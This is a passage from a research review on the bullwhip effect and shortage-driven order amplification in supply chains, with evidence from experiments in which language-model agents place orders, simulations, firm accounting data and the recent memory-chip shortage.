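The table leaves out some small later corrections and the time orders take to move up the chain. One misplaced case at the retailer makes the factory's orders swing by about nine cases from one week to the next.

Every other tier makes errors of its own. An error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the variance of that tier's orders, because the tier first makes the error and then reverses it. Each tier further up multiplies this by at least the gain G, the bullwhip ratio of a single tier. If the errors are equally large everywhere, then at the kth tier from the customer:

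decision part ≥ 2σ² × (1 + G + G² + … + Gᵏ⁻¹)

The settings in the table give a gain of 2.6. For four tiers and errors with a variance of 1, the bound is 2 × (1 + 2.6 + 6.76 + 17.58), or about 56. The exact value is about 65.

Slower forecasts help less with this problem than with ordinary amplification. A smoothing weight of 0.05 reduces the gain to 1.32, so customer demand with a variance of 1 reaches the factory with a variance of only about 3, but the decision part is still at least 13. With fixed targets and a gain of one, demand is not amplified at all, but the decision part at the factory is still 8 because each of the four tiers adds 2.

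Whether decisions matter more than demand depends on the size of the agents' errors. The comparison above assumes a variance of 1 for both. Random demand between zero and eight cases has a variance of 6.67, so with a gain of 1.32 it would contribute at least 20 to the variance at the factory, compared with 13 from decisions. A firm would have to measure its agent's inconsistency to know which contribution is larger.

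The theorem also assumes that lead times are fixed and that orders can fall below zero, as if firms could return goods. It assumes that every tier counts its whole supply line, which language-model agents often fail to do. Errors are assumed to be independent from week to week and from tier to tier, which is doubtful for language models. An agent that can see its past orders may repeat a misjudgement, and a lasting error adds less variance than the theorem implies. If an agent's target is one case too high every week, for example, only its first order changes. Four copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, and the effects could add up or partly cancel.

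Long and colleagues use the theorem to explain why voting failed, arguing that the remaining tiers amplify any error left after a vote. But under the theorem, halving the variance of the errors also halves the decision part at every tier. The theorem therefore explains why voting cannot remove the instability completely, but not why it made so little difference.

The growth over time is also hard to explain with the theorem alone. Long and colleagues prove that run-to-run variance at a given tier never falls as the game goes on. But with the settings in the table, variance at the factory would nearly reach its maximum by about week 5 and then level off. If the spread in the experiments kept growing well past that point, the most likely cause is something the theorem leaves out, such as overreaction to shortages. This is better evidence that the agents' policy is at fault than the voting experiment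 is.

### Reruns and failed calls in MANGO Arena

Amar found similar instability with a newer model and a different game. After the first round of MANGO Arena, Amar replayed GPT-6 Luna's games with the same prompts, settings and random seeds. The seeds fix the random draws, so customers bought the same amounts in both runs. The table shows the bullwhip ratios in the games with a fire at the supplier, with the first run before the arrow and the second after it.

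| Tier | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11.0 → 13.6 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 14.2 → 14.3 |
| Distributor | 10.5 → 65.2 | 5.9 → 36.6 | 14.2 → 13.7 |
| Factory | 88.6 → 132.6 | 6.9 → 113.4 | 83.1 → 52.2 |
| Supplier | 8.0 → 134.2 | 6.6 → 94.2 | 94.2 → 28.0 |

With the first seed, the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2, although customer demand and the fire were the same. The retailer's ratios barely changed in any of the three games, and the largest changes were at the factory and the supplier. Long and colleagues found the same upstream pattern with Qwen-3 4B.

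The reruns also changed a conclusion about the fire. In the first round, Luna's average ratio at the factory was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one. In the second round, it was 17.1 without a fire and 99.4 with one, so the fire seemed to make amplification almost six times worse. Some model calls had failed in the first round's games without a fire, which makes that round's comparison less reliable, but three games per condition are clearly too few to measure the fire's effect.

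Larger differences were consistent between rounds. In both, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through rule at every tier, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the order-up-to rule at every tier. Amar ran GLM 5.3 Flash only once, so its results can't be checked this way.

The failed calls also distorted the results. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's produced no valid order. The game recorded each failure as both an order of zero and a broken rule, which made the models appear to break rules more often and order more erratically. The missed orders could also look like batching, since a company that misses an order has to catch up later.

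Luna's calls failed because the game sent more than the 20 requests a minute that the account allowed, and slowing the requests down solved this. Some of DeepSeek's answers hit the length limit before they reached an order, so Amar tripled the limit to 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Even then, DeepSeek used all 12,000 on hidden reasoning in seven calls and gave no answer. An early draft of the study attributed Luna's unusual first-round results to failed calls. But no calls failed in either run of the games in the table, so failures could not explain the differences there.

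*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and discards runs that failed for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit, before measuring an agent's consistency. Calls that failed because of Luna's request limit should be discarded in the same way. The calls in which DeepSeek reasoned endlessly should be kept, because the model itself failed to make a decision and discarding them would make it look more reliable than it is. Either kind of failure leaves a real supplier without an order, so a firm's ordering system needs a more sensible fallback than ordering zero when the model does not answer.

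### How many runs a comparison needs

One run, or even three, gives little information about an agent this variable. GPT-5 mini's cost has a standard deviation of $906, so 30 runs give its average cost to within about $320 either way at 95% confidence. Three runs give it only to within about $2,250, which is more than the average itself. A study would need about 70 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in cost between two agents with this much variation. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before an experiment, particularly when the expected improvement is small.

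By this standard, some of the differences between language models in the beer game are too small to interpret. The $62 gap between GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick over 20 weeks could easily be due to chance. When Long and colleagues reworded the goal, GPT-5 mini's average cost rose by $478. That is about two standard errors if the new wording left the spread of costs unchanged, so the result is borderline. The $4,951 gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini is far too large to be due to chance.

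Estimating the average bullwhip ratio can take even more runs than estimating the average cost, because a few extreme games can dominate the average. Jiang and colleagues ran 32 games for each team, and the standard deviation of order variance was still larger than the mean in all four single-model teams. For DeepSeek-V3, the mean was 39 and the standard deviation was 65. Some of this spread comes from differences between tiers rather than between runs.

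Running several demand patterns several times each can be a better use of extra runs than repeating one pattern more often, because it measures both the variation from the agents' decisions and the variation from demand. Long and colleagues repeated one demand pattern 30 times, which isolates the variation from decisions, but only for that pattern. In their experiment with typhoon warnings, Joo and colleagues ran each condition once on each of ten demand patterns, so they could not separate the model's randomness from variation in demand.

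Joo and colleagues removed some of the noise by reusing an agent's earlier answer whenever it received an identical prompt for the same demand pattern. They were comparing the same chain with and without a warning, and chance differences before the warning would have blurred the comparison. Reusing answers kept the two versions identical until the warning appeared. After that, the prompts differed and the model answered each one afresh, so chance could again make the two versions diverge.

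## Warnings, shortages and cascades

A change in customer demand moves through a supply chain one tier at a time, but news of a shortage can reach every firm at once and give each of them a reason to order more than usual. Ordering extra makes sense for a single buyer, but it leaves less for the others, and their own extra orders make the shortage worse.

### Shortage gaming

Shortage gaming means ordering more than one needs because supply is rationed or may soon be. Suppose two retailers each need 100 cases a week, but their supplier can ship only 150 in total. The supplier divides the cases in proportion to orders, and any unfilled part of an order lapses.

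| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| 200 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| 800 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 1,200 |

If both retailers order what they need, each ends up 25 cases short. Retailer A can get its full 100 by ordering 200, which reduces B's share. B can then get its own 100 by ordering 400, and A has to order 800 to recover. No pair of orders gives both retailers 100 cases, so the orders can keep escalating. By then, the supplier has orders for 1,200 cases when the retailers need only 200. If it doubles its capacity in response, the shortage ends, both retailers go back to ordering 100, and a third of the capacity stands idle.

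Fear of a shortage can create one. In a simple example, a supplier can ship 200 cases, which is enough for buyers A and B. But if A orders 150 as a precaution and B orders 100, and the supplier divides the cases in proportion to their orders, A receives 120 and B receives 80. B is now short and has a good reason to order more next week.

Better calculation will not prevent this, because ordering 200 in the second row is the correct calculation. A cost for ordering too much would deter it. In the beer game, unfilled orders stay on the books and the goods eventually arrive, so a player who inflates an order later pays for the excess. Whether agents have a reason to game a shortage therefore depends on the terms of supply as well as on the agents.

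Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, modelled retailers that inflate their orders during a shortage. The bubble in orders was smaller when the supplier could add capacity quickly, and the system was more stable when retailers took longer to notice that deliveries were slowing. Software that checks deliveries every day would notice sooner than a busy manager, which is normally an advantage but in this model makes the bubble harder to control.

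### People who hoard without a reason

People also inflate their orders when they have nothing to gain from it. In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) built on Croson and colleagues' constant-demand beer game, in which no rival could take a player's share. About 20% of players still showed significant hoarding, raising their stock targets and orders when deliveries faltered. Sterman adds in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22% placed orders more than 25 times customer demand.

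An earlier conference paper describes how this can happen. Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, analysed 240 players in several versions of the constant-demand game. Only nine ordered exactly four cases every week, and the largest single order was for 40,000. (The data seem to overlap with those of Croson and colleagues, so this is not a fully independent confirmation of their results.)

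A player who wants four cases a week and waits four weeks for delivery needs 16 cases on order. If the supplier runs short and ships only two cases a week, 16 cases on order look like an eight-week wait. To keep receiving four a week with that wait, the player would need 32 on order, so they order 16 more. The extra order adds to the supplier's backlog and makes the wait longer, so the player concludes that even 32 is too few.

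Dogan and Sterman tested an ordering rule that included this loop. For most players it explained orders no better than Sterman's original rule, but it did much better for 16 players whose orders the original rule described badly. Among the 11 who were not running factories, the average share of variation explained rose from 24% to 56%. These figures overstate the improvement because Dogan and Sterman picked the players whose fit improved most and used the best of several versions of the rule for each. The result is reasonable evidence that a minority of people get caught in the loop, but not a good measure of how strongly it affects them.

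Sterman and Dogan speculate that the urge to hoard evolved as a response to scarce resources and that stress can set it off. If so, this affects which remedies work. Sterman gives the example of petrol shortages, including one after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, when a driver whose tank was three-quarters full joined a half-mile queue. Limits on purchases should shorten such queues if drivers are acting rationally, but if they are panicking, limits may convince more of them that there is a shortage.

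The same loop can occur with software, which has no such urge. An agent that uses the order-up-to rule and re-estimates its lead time from late deliveries will raise its target in the same way. This is sound practice for a single firm, because it needs more on order when the wait is longer. It becomes harmful when the firm's own orders lengthened the wait.

### A typhoon that may not arrive

Joo and colleagues tested how current language models respond to a threat of scarcity. Their supply chain has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy between zero and eight units a day, and the agents know this. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two days to arrive. The same model runs all four companies as separate agents, each aiming to minimize the cost of the whole chain. The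 prompt lists the company's own stock, backlog, supply line and past orders, but not the other companies' stock.

On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for about three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The authority announces its decision on day 16. If the port closes, no cargo passes from day 17 to day 19, and cargo then moves slowly until about day 31. These figures come largely from records of how real typhoons affected port traffic. Each chain also faces the same typhoon with no warning before the announcement, so the difference in cost shows what the warning was worth.

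Only the importer's orders on days 11 and 12 can arrive before the port closes. A closure cuts off about 12 units, so at a 50% chance the expected loss is six units. Joo and colleagues tried adding buffers of different sizes to an order-up-to rule. The best buffer, half the expected loss and held only by the importer, saved 6.3 per run over 1,000 demand paths (simulated sequences of customer purchases) and 7.8 on the ten paths used for the language models. A buffer equal to the full expected loss roughly broke even, and one four times as large cost 110.9. Using the warning well therefore saved only a little, while overreacting to it was expensive.

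The table gives averages over the ten paths. Extra orders are totals for the whole chain over days 11 to 15 when the update was for the worse. The last column gives the agents' supply-line weights as percentages.

| Chain | Cost in calm weather | Change in cost from the warning | Extra units ordered | Supply line counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to with best buffer | 593 | −7.8 | 7 | 100% |
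| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17.0 | 12.5 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26.3 | 25.7 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +61.9 | 46.8 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169.4 | 33.1 | 27% or less |

In calm conditions, the language models ordered more steadily than in most earlier experiments. The average bullwhip ratio was below one at every tier with all four models, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found average ratios of 4.4 to 8.8 with older models and the same demand pattern. The newer models may be better at the task, but their prompt also gave them the demand distribution and the full supply line, so it is unclear which made the difference. Supply chains run by Opus and Sonnet also cost 44% and 77% more, respectively, than those run by the order-up-to rule, mainly because they held more stock.

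The warning raised the average cost of all four language-model chains. Costs rose on all ten demand paths for Opus and Sonnet (p = 0.002 for each). The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, although Sol did significantly worse than the best simple rule (p = 0.027). Sonnet's response to the warning cost three to six times what the typhoon would be expected to cost a well-run chain with no warning, depending on which demand paths are used for the comparison.

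False alarms account for most of Terra's and Sol's losses and a little under half of Opus's and Sonnet's. But on average, none of the four chains gained from the warning even when the port did close.

A firm that monitored only bullwhip ratios would have missed most of this. When the update was for the worse and the port then closed, the average ratios of Terra, Sol and Opus stayed below one. Only Sonnet's went above one, reaching about 1.4 or 1.5 at the importer and the factory. Opus's orders were smooth, but it still lost 61.9 per run because it ordered too much.

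### Why a buffer at every tier drains the importer

Only the importer's deliveries pass through the port. The retailer and the wholesaler can keep receiving goods during a closure as long as the importer has stock, so the importer should hold the buffer. Any extra stock the other two build up has to come from the importer.

Suppose every company raises its target by six units on day 11, and each supplier has the goods to ship. The importer's extra six units arrive on day 15. But the wholesaler takes six units from the importer on day 13, then another six on day 15 to replace what it sent to the retailer. The importer orders replacements immediately, but they are due on days 17 and 19, when the port is shut. It therefore enters the closure with six fewer units than if nobody had prepared.

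Simulations with the order-up-to rule show the same effect. In the case where all four companies added the full buffer, the update was for the worse and the port closed, the retailer's backlog fell from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day), but the importer's rose from 107.9 to 146.6. Including extra storage costs, the chain paid 77.6 more than it would have without a warning. None of the buffer sizes that Joo and colleagues tried saved money when every tier added the buffer.

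Sol, Opus and Sonnet stocked up at every tier, although each prompt showed where the port was. In one typical explanation, the Sonnet retailer argued for "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". The Opus and Sonnet companies mentioned the typhoon or the port in every reason they gave during the warning. Terra's importer did so in 97% of its reasons, but the other three Terra companies did so in only about half of theirs, and Terra's retailer and wholesaler ordered hardly anything extra.

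This resembles shortage gaming, as Joo and colleagues point out, but no agent was inflating its order to win a larger share. The agents were all supposed to minimize the same total cost, and each added a buffer that looked modest from its own position. A common goal was not enough to coordinate them. Agents working for separate firms would have even less reason to leave the stock with the importer.

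### What set Sonnet apart

Overreaction alone does not explain the ranking. Opus ordered more extra units than Sonnet during the warning but lost about a third as much. Order-up-to chains with buffers matched to Sonnet's overall reaction lost 23 to 37, compared with Sonnet's 169.4.

The Sonnet agents gave much less weight to what they had already ordered. The importer gave goods on order 27% of the weight it gave to stock, and the wholesaler 13%, both below the average of 34% that Sterman estimated for people. The retailer and the factory ordered more when more was on its way. An agent like this can add a "small buffer" every day without accounting for the one it ordered the day before.

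Timing made the losses worse. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on the two days when an importer's order could still arrive before the port closed, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. From day 16 to day 19, when the importer's new orders could no longer arrive before the port reopened, Sonnet's chain ordered 30.8 units more than it would have without a warning, while the other chains ordered less. Sonnet's wholesaler kept drawing stock from the importer, whose backlog tripled from 63.7 to 191.3 unit-days when the update was for the worse and the port closed.

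The share of the supply line that each model counted separates Sonnet from the other three models, but it does not explain how those three rank by losses. Opus counted about as much of its supply line as Sol did and lost more than twice as much. The pattern is also only a correlation across four models that differ in many ways. Joo and colleagues suggest testing it directly by showing each agent its inventory position in the prompt and checking whether the losses shrink.

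The experiment has other limits. All four models ran at low reasoning effort, with one wording of the prompt. Ten demand paths are enough to detect Sonnet's loss but not a gain as small as the best simple rule's. The simulation had one port, one length of closure, no alternative route and a factory with unlimited capacity. A longer closure could make early stockpiling more valuable. In eight variations on the simulation, including a slower recovery and a higher cost of backlog, the best buffer was still only a quarter or half of the expected loss. However, Joo and colleagues tried these variations only with simple rules.

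### Early alerts about drug shortages

A warning can also encourage suppliers to produce more, which the typhoon experiment could not show. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang et al., 2025) simulates the American market for a drug, with language-model agents as the regulator, the manufacturers and a group of hospitals that buys the drug. When a manufacturer loses capacity, the others can pay to expand, but the new capacity takes one round, representing three months, to build. They have to decide without knowing how long the disruption will last or whether their competitors are expanding too.

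Cui and colleagues compared a regulator that warned of shortages early with one that announced them only after confirming them. Early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. The buyer stocked up because storing extra drugs cost less than running out, whereas a manufacturer risked being left with capacity it could not use if it expanded for a shortage that never came.

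Regulators still have reason to make announcements. In another set of cases, simulated shortages lasted on average 4.5% longer than the real ones when the regulator made announcements, and 19.1% longer when it made none. Without a public signal, manufacturers were more cautious about expanding, and the buyer stockpiled anyway once deliveries fell short. Alerts cause problems when they give buyers a reason to act before manufacturers have one.

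The stockpiling result is weaker than it looks because Cui and colleagues ran that comparison on cases that their simulation reproduced badly. The simulated shortages in this group ended about 35% sooner than the real ones. A simple baseline, in which a model predicted the whole course of the shortage at once, had a smaller error. The simulation also has a single buyer, so it cannot show hospitals competing for the same drug. Rival buyers would also have the motive of the two retailers in the rationing example, so stockpiling could increase more in a real market.

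### From chains to networks

A chain has one supplier at each tier, but real firms usually need several inputs and can buy some of them from more than one supplier. Whether a stockout spreads depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Cui and colleagues describe the 2009 US shortage of the anaesthetic propofol, when two large manufacturers halted production and the only one left could not make up the difference.

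In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) model a supply network in which a firm can produce only if it obtains every one of its essential inputs. The firm has a few possible suppliers for each input, and each of these relationships works with probability x. The supplier must also be able to produce, which requires its own inputs, and so on up the network.

Take an example in which every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a share r of suppliers can produce, a given supplier delivers with probability xr. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)², and the firm needs both inputs, so in a very deep network:

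r = [1 − (1 − xr)²]²

In this model, about 86% of firms can produce when supply relationships work 85% of the time, but none can when they work 84% of the time. Elliott and colleagues call such a point a precipice. If each firm needed only one input, the same change would reduce the share of firms able to produce from 96.9% to 96.4%. Backup suppliers protect a firm well against isolated failures, but when every product needs several specialized inputs, a slight drop in reliability everywhere can bring down the whole network.

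Total collapse requires a very deep network, because the losses build up from tier to tier. With ten tiers of specialized suppliers, the fall from 85% to 84% reduces the share of working firms only from about 87% to 83%. A fall to 80% reduces it to about 42%. Real networks have a limited number of specialized tiers, so the danger is better described as a steep decline than as a sudden total collapse.

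In Elliott and colleagues' model, firms also decide how much to spend on making their supply relationships reliable. Under a range of conditions, their choices leave the network on the precipice, where a planner acting for everyone would never put it. Each firm pays for its own reliability, but much of the benefit goes to firms further down the network.

The model has no stocks or ordering decisions, so it does not show whether procurement agents would push a network closer to collapse. It does suggest that failures shared by many agents are more worrying than isolated ones. If one agent orders badly, customers with a second supplier can survive it. If many firms used the same AI model and it misjudged the same kind of situation, all of their supply relationships could become slightly less reliable at once. Agents might also improve reliability, for instance by finding replacement suppliers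 faster.

Data from the 2011 earthquake in Japan confirm that disruptions spread, though less sharply than in a sudden collapse. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the earthquake's effects through records covering about half of the country's firms. The four hardest-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output. The table shows how much sales growth fell in the following year at firms elsewhere in the network, relative to firms more distantly connected to the disaster area.

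| Connection to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers of customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers of suppliers | 2.1 |

The damage spread to both suppliers and customers, because a ruined factory stops buying as well as selling, and it faded with distance. Using a model fitted to these data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. By this estimate, more than half of the damage came through those links. They also cite American evidence from Barrot and Sauvagnat that a disruption spreads to a customer's other suppliers only when the affected firm's product is hard to replace. These findings do not separate the effect of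 missing parts from that of panicked ordering, because the Japanese data record yearly sales rather than orders.

Researchers have tested AI agents in supply networks, but even the most relevant experiments leave out much of what makes cascades dangerous. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona trained up to 24 agents in one network, but rewarded all of them for the network's total profit and did not measure how failures spread. Amar's game with language models included a fire at the supplier, but its four companies formed a single line. ShortageSim has up to ten manufacturers but only one buyer. A fuller test would have several language-model buyers compete for inputs that are hard to replace, and would stop production at any firm that lacked one. It would also compare networks where every firm uses the same model with networks where firms use different models, because backup suppliers cannot make up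 for a misjudgement that all the firms share.

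## Records from firms: real amplification and automated ordering in use

Company accounts offer a rough test of whether real trade swings as the beer game does. Accounts rarely list orders, but they give the cost of the goods a firm sold and the value of its inventory. From these, researchers can work out how much came in:

goods in = goods sold + change in inventory

If goods come in more unevenly than they go out, the firm amplifies demand.

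### Two studies with different answers

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) applied this test to whole US industries. Wholesale industries amplified the variability of demand, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not. Manufacturers also did not face much more volatile demand than retailers, although they would if orders became more variable at every step upstream.

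Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, used the quarterly accounts of 4,297 US companies from 1974 to 2008. About 65% of them amplified demand. On average, the variance of goods coming in was 15.8% higher than the variance of the firm's own sales, a bullwhip ratio of about 1.16. The table splits this average into parts, each as a percentage of the variance of sales, where a positive number means amplification.

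| Sector | Overall | Regular seasonal changes | Surprises with under three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2 | −12.5 | +4.6 |
| Wholesale | +17.8 | −3.6 | +8.0 |
| Manufacturing | +19.6 | −3.9 | +11.4 |
| Mining, oil and gas | +10.0 | −1.8 | +6.6 |
| All firms | +15.8 | −5.0 | +10.0 |

The two studies agree about wholesalers, which amplify, and retailers, which on average do not. Their real disagreement is about manufacturing.

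### Seasons, smoothing and pooled data

In every sector, firms amplified unexpected changes in sales and smoothed seasonal ones. General merchandise stores are the clearest case. They smoothed seasonal changes so heavily that their purchases varied much less than their sales overall (−26.6%), but they still amplified unexpected changes.

Smoothing makes sense for a firm that pays for uneven work. A factory that makes all its goods in the month it sells them needs overtime or outside help at the peak and has idle machines for the rest of the year, so it is cheaper to start early and store the goods. In Bray and Mendelson's model, whether a firm should amplify demand depends on whether it costs more to have the wrong amount of stock or the wrong amount of production capacity. In the beer game, players pay only for stock and backlog, and the factory has unlimited capacity, so they have no reason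 to smooth, and neither does a procurement agent whose instructions mention only those two costs.

Pooling data from many firms makes smoothing look more important than it is for any one firm. Suppose an industry has 100 identical firms, and each firm's sales have a variance of 10 from seasonal changes and 10 from surprises. Each firm halves the seasonal variance in its purchases and doubles the variance from surprises. Its purchases then have a variance of 5 + 20 = 25, compared with 20 for its sales, so its bullwhip ratio is 1.25. Seasonal changes affect all the firms at the same time, but the surprises are independent and mostly cancel out. Across the industry, the seasonal variance of sales is 100,000 and the variance from surprises is only 1,000. The purchases have a variance of 50,000 + 2,000 = 52,000, so the industry's ratio is about 0.51, although every firm in it amplifies demand.

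Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification fell as they pooled firms into broader industries, from 15.8% for single firms to 5.5%, then 1.2%, then −1.7%.

Pooling probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Bray and Mendelson applied their method to the industry data that Cachon and colleagues had used, they still found average amplification of 11.1%. Cachon and colleagues had measured growth rates instead of amounts, which may account for some of the difference. The average can also be positive even if many industries do not amplify. Bray and Mendelson report that Cachon and colleagues found amplification in 39 of 75 industries, and in 61 after removing seasonal variation.

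Pooling would not hide overreactions that many firms share, for example because their agents run the same model.

### How real firms compare with the beer game

Firms amplify far less in these accounts than players do in the game. Four tiers that each had the average ratio of 1.16 would have a combined ratio of about 1.8, compared with 45 in Sterman's games. But only 24% of the companies had amplification between half and twice the average, and 35% did not amplify at all. Bray and Mendelson warn that case studies probably favour companies with a visible problem, so a famous example from one firm is a poor guide to the rest.

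Another approach compares firms that trade with each other. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked 5,494 American buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009, using a rule that makes companies disclose their major customers. Variability grew by an average of 90% from one tier to the next. Order variance among Croson and Donohue's students grew by about 75% per tier, so on this measure real supply chains seem to amplify variability at least as much as the students did. The comparison is loose because a supplier also serves other customers and makes its own decisions, so not all of the extra variability comes from the orders of the buyer in the data.

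The timing of the amplification also differs from the game. About half of the amplification of non-seasonal changes came from changes that firms learned of less than three months ahead, but 30% came from changes they could anticipate more than nine months ahead, so managers' panicked reactions to the current week's orders can't explain that part.

Quarterly accounts can hide the swings that the experiments measure. In the first worked example, the forgetful agent's weekly orders ranged from zero to 24 cases, but over the 13 weeks from week 5 to week 17 it ordered 104 cases, exactly as many as customers bought. Accounts for the same quarter would record deliveries instead of orders, and show 120 cases received and 104 sold. That would look like a modest build-up of stock, even though the wholesaler had to handle six weeks of heavy orders followed by none.

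Bray and Mendelson checked for this kind of distortion. Average amplification in the industry data differed little between monthly and quarterly periods, at 11.1% and 12.6%. Merging similar companies in pairs, to imitate the way accounts merge a company's products, raised the average only from 15.8% to 17.5%. These results are reassuring about monthly and quarterly data, but Bray and Mendelson couldn't use their data to check week-to-week changes, the scale at which language-model agents batched their orders in MANGO Arena.

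### Double ordering in the memory-chip shortage

Accounts also miss most shortage gaming, because an order that a supplier never fills brings in no goods and the formula does not count it. Evidence of inflated orders has to come from people in the trade, and the memory chip market is a current example.

The latest cycle began with a glut. In early 2023, average stocks of DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and phones, amounted to 31 weeks of supply, according to Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025). Samsung cut production because orders had weakened. SK Hynix followed several months later, and chipmakers kept cutting throughout 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron team up to block memory hoarding* (2026).

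By October 2025 the market had reversed. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, said that customers who had been "swimming in" server memory six or eight months earlier were now scrambling for it, and that "double/triple ordering" was under way. A customer who double-orders requests the same chips from two suppliers, hoping to cancel one order later, and neither supplier can tell that the demand is duplicated.

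Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) describes even less informative orders, which gave the supplier no idea how much the customers needed. Two people briefed on the talks said Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had asked Micron for open-ended orders, offering to take as much as it could deliver at any price. Smaller buyers hoarded too. One trader in Beijing held 20,000 chips in the hope of higher prices, and a computer shop in Tokyo limited each customer to eight memory and storage products.

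The published figures for stocks disagree about the level but agree about the direction.

| Period | Average DRAM stock (Cyprus Mail) | Stock at DRAM suppliers (Reuters, from TrendForce) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 31 weeks | – |
| Late 2024 | 10 weeks | 13–17 weeks |
| July 2025 | – | 3–8 weeks |
| Late 2025 | 8 weeks | 2–4 weeks |

In early 2026 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron began checking whether orders were genuine by asking customers who their own customers were and how much those customers had ordered, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. Samsung's DRAM stock had fallen to about six weeks' supply, roughly half the usual level. Tom's Hardware interprets the checks as an attempt to prevent another swing into oversupply.

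It is hard to say how much of this was a bullwhip. Much of the shortage had ordinary causes. Chipmakers had moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, just as companies were replacing old servers and sales of computers and phones were higher than expected. Double ordering added to the shortage, but none of these reports estimates how many orders were duplicates. Gonnerman was well placed to notice duplicates but has a commercial interest as a seller of scarce chips. The memory makers' checks are somewhat stronger evidence, because a supplier that trusted its largest customers' orders would be unlikely to risk annoying them by checking.

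The shortage had not ended by late 2026. By August, manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 capacity, according to industry sources (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). In November, a Japanese distributor stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expected the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thought supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

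Others already expected the next glut. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' fears of oversupply. In November, the analyst Jim Handy told Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that prices would eventually fall back to their 2024 level and that chipmakers' gross margins could drop from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had lost about a third of their value in three months.

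Both forecasts can be right, because new capacity takes at least two years to build. Handy traces the shortage to production plans based on two-year-old demand projections that proved too low. Producers who plan from today's orders could build too much. But Handy expects the collapse to come from technology companies cutting their AI spending, not from duplicate orders disappearing, so a glut in 2028 would not prove that buyers had inflated their orders during the shortage.

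AI's need for chips is behind this episode. When the reports describe buyers' behavior, the buyers are people, including executives from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent who flew to South Korea to lobby for supplies. A procurement agent in the same market would face the same rationing and rivals that may be double-ordering.

### Managers who override the system

Many firms already let software calculate orders, but often a person can change the result. Records from such firms therefore reflect both the software's calculations and people's changes to them.

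*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers departed from the system's recommendations on both when and how much to order. They constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to place orders when the system recommended none.

Postponing orders makes them lumpier, as batching does. Rushing an order can make them smoother, for instance when a manager spreads the deliveries for a promotion over several days. Whether a supplier would benefit from full automation depends on which kind of override is more common, but the experiment focused on the managers' behaviour and the stores' inventory, not on suppliers.

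Managers may also have information that the system lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, give this as the reason most firms still allow overrides. At a car parts retailer, they tested how profit changed when merchants could overrule a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to drop. The experiment therefore has little bearing on how steadily the retailer ordered.

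*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain in which merchants could change the inputs to the forecast. When a system orders up to a target that covers several weeks of forecast demand, a change to the weekly forecast moves the target by several times as much, so a merchant may add more to an order than they realize. A merchant who changes the order directly can see how many cases they are adding.

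### Before and after automation

Bray and Mendelson compared amplification before 1995 with amplification from 1995 to 2008, when information technology was becoming cheaper much faster. Among 492 companies with enough data for both periods, average amplification fell by a third. This is a much cruder test of automation than comparing the variability of a firm's orders before and after it automated ordering.

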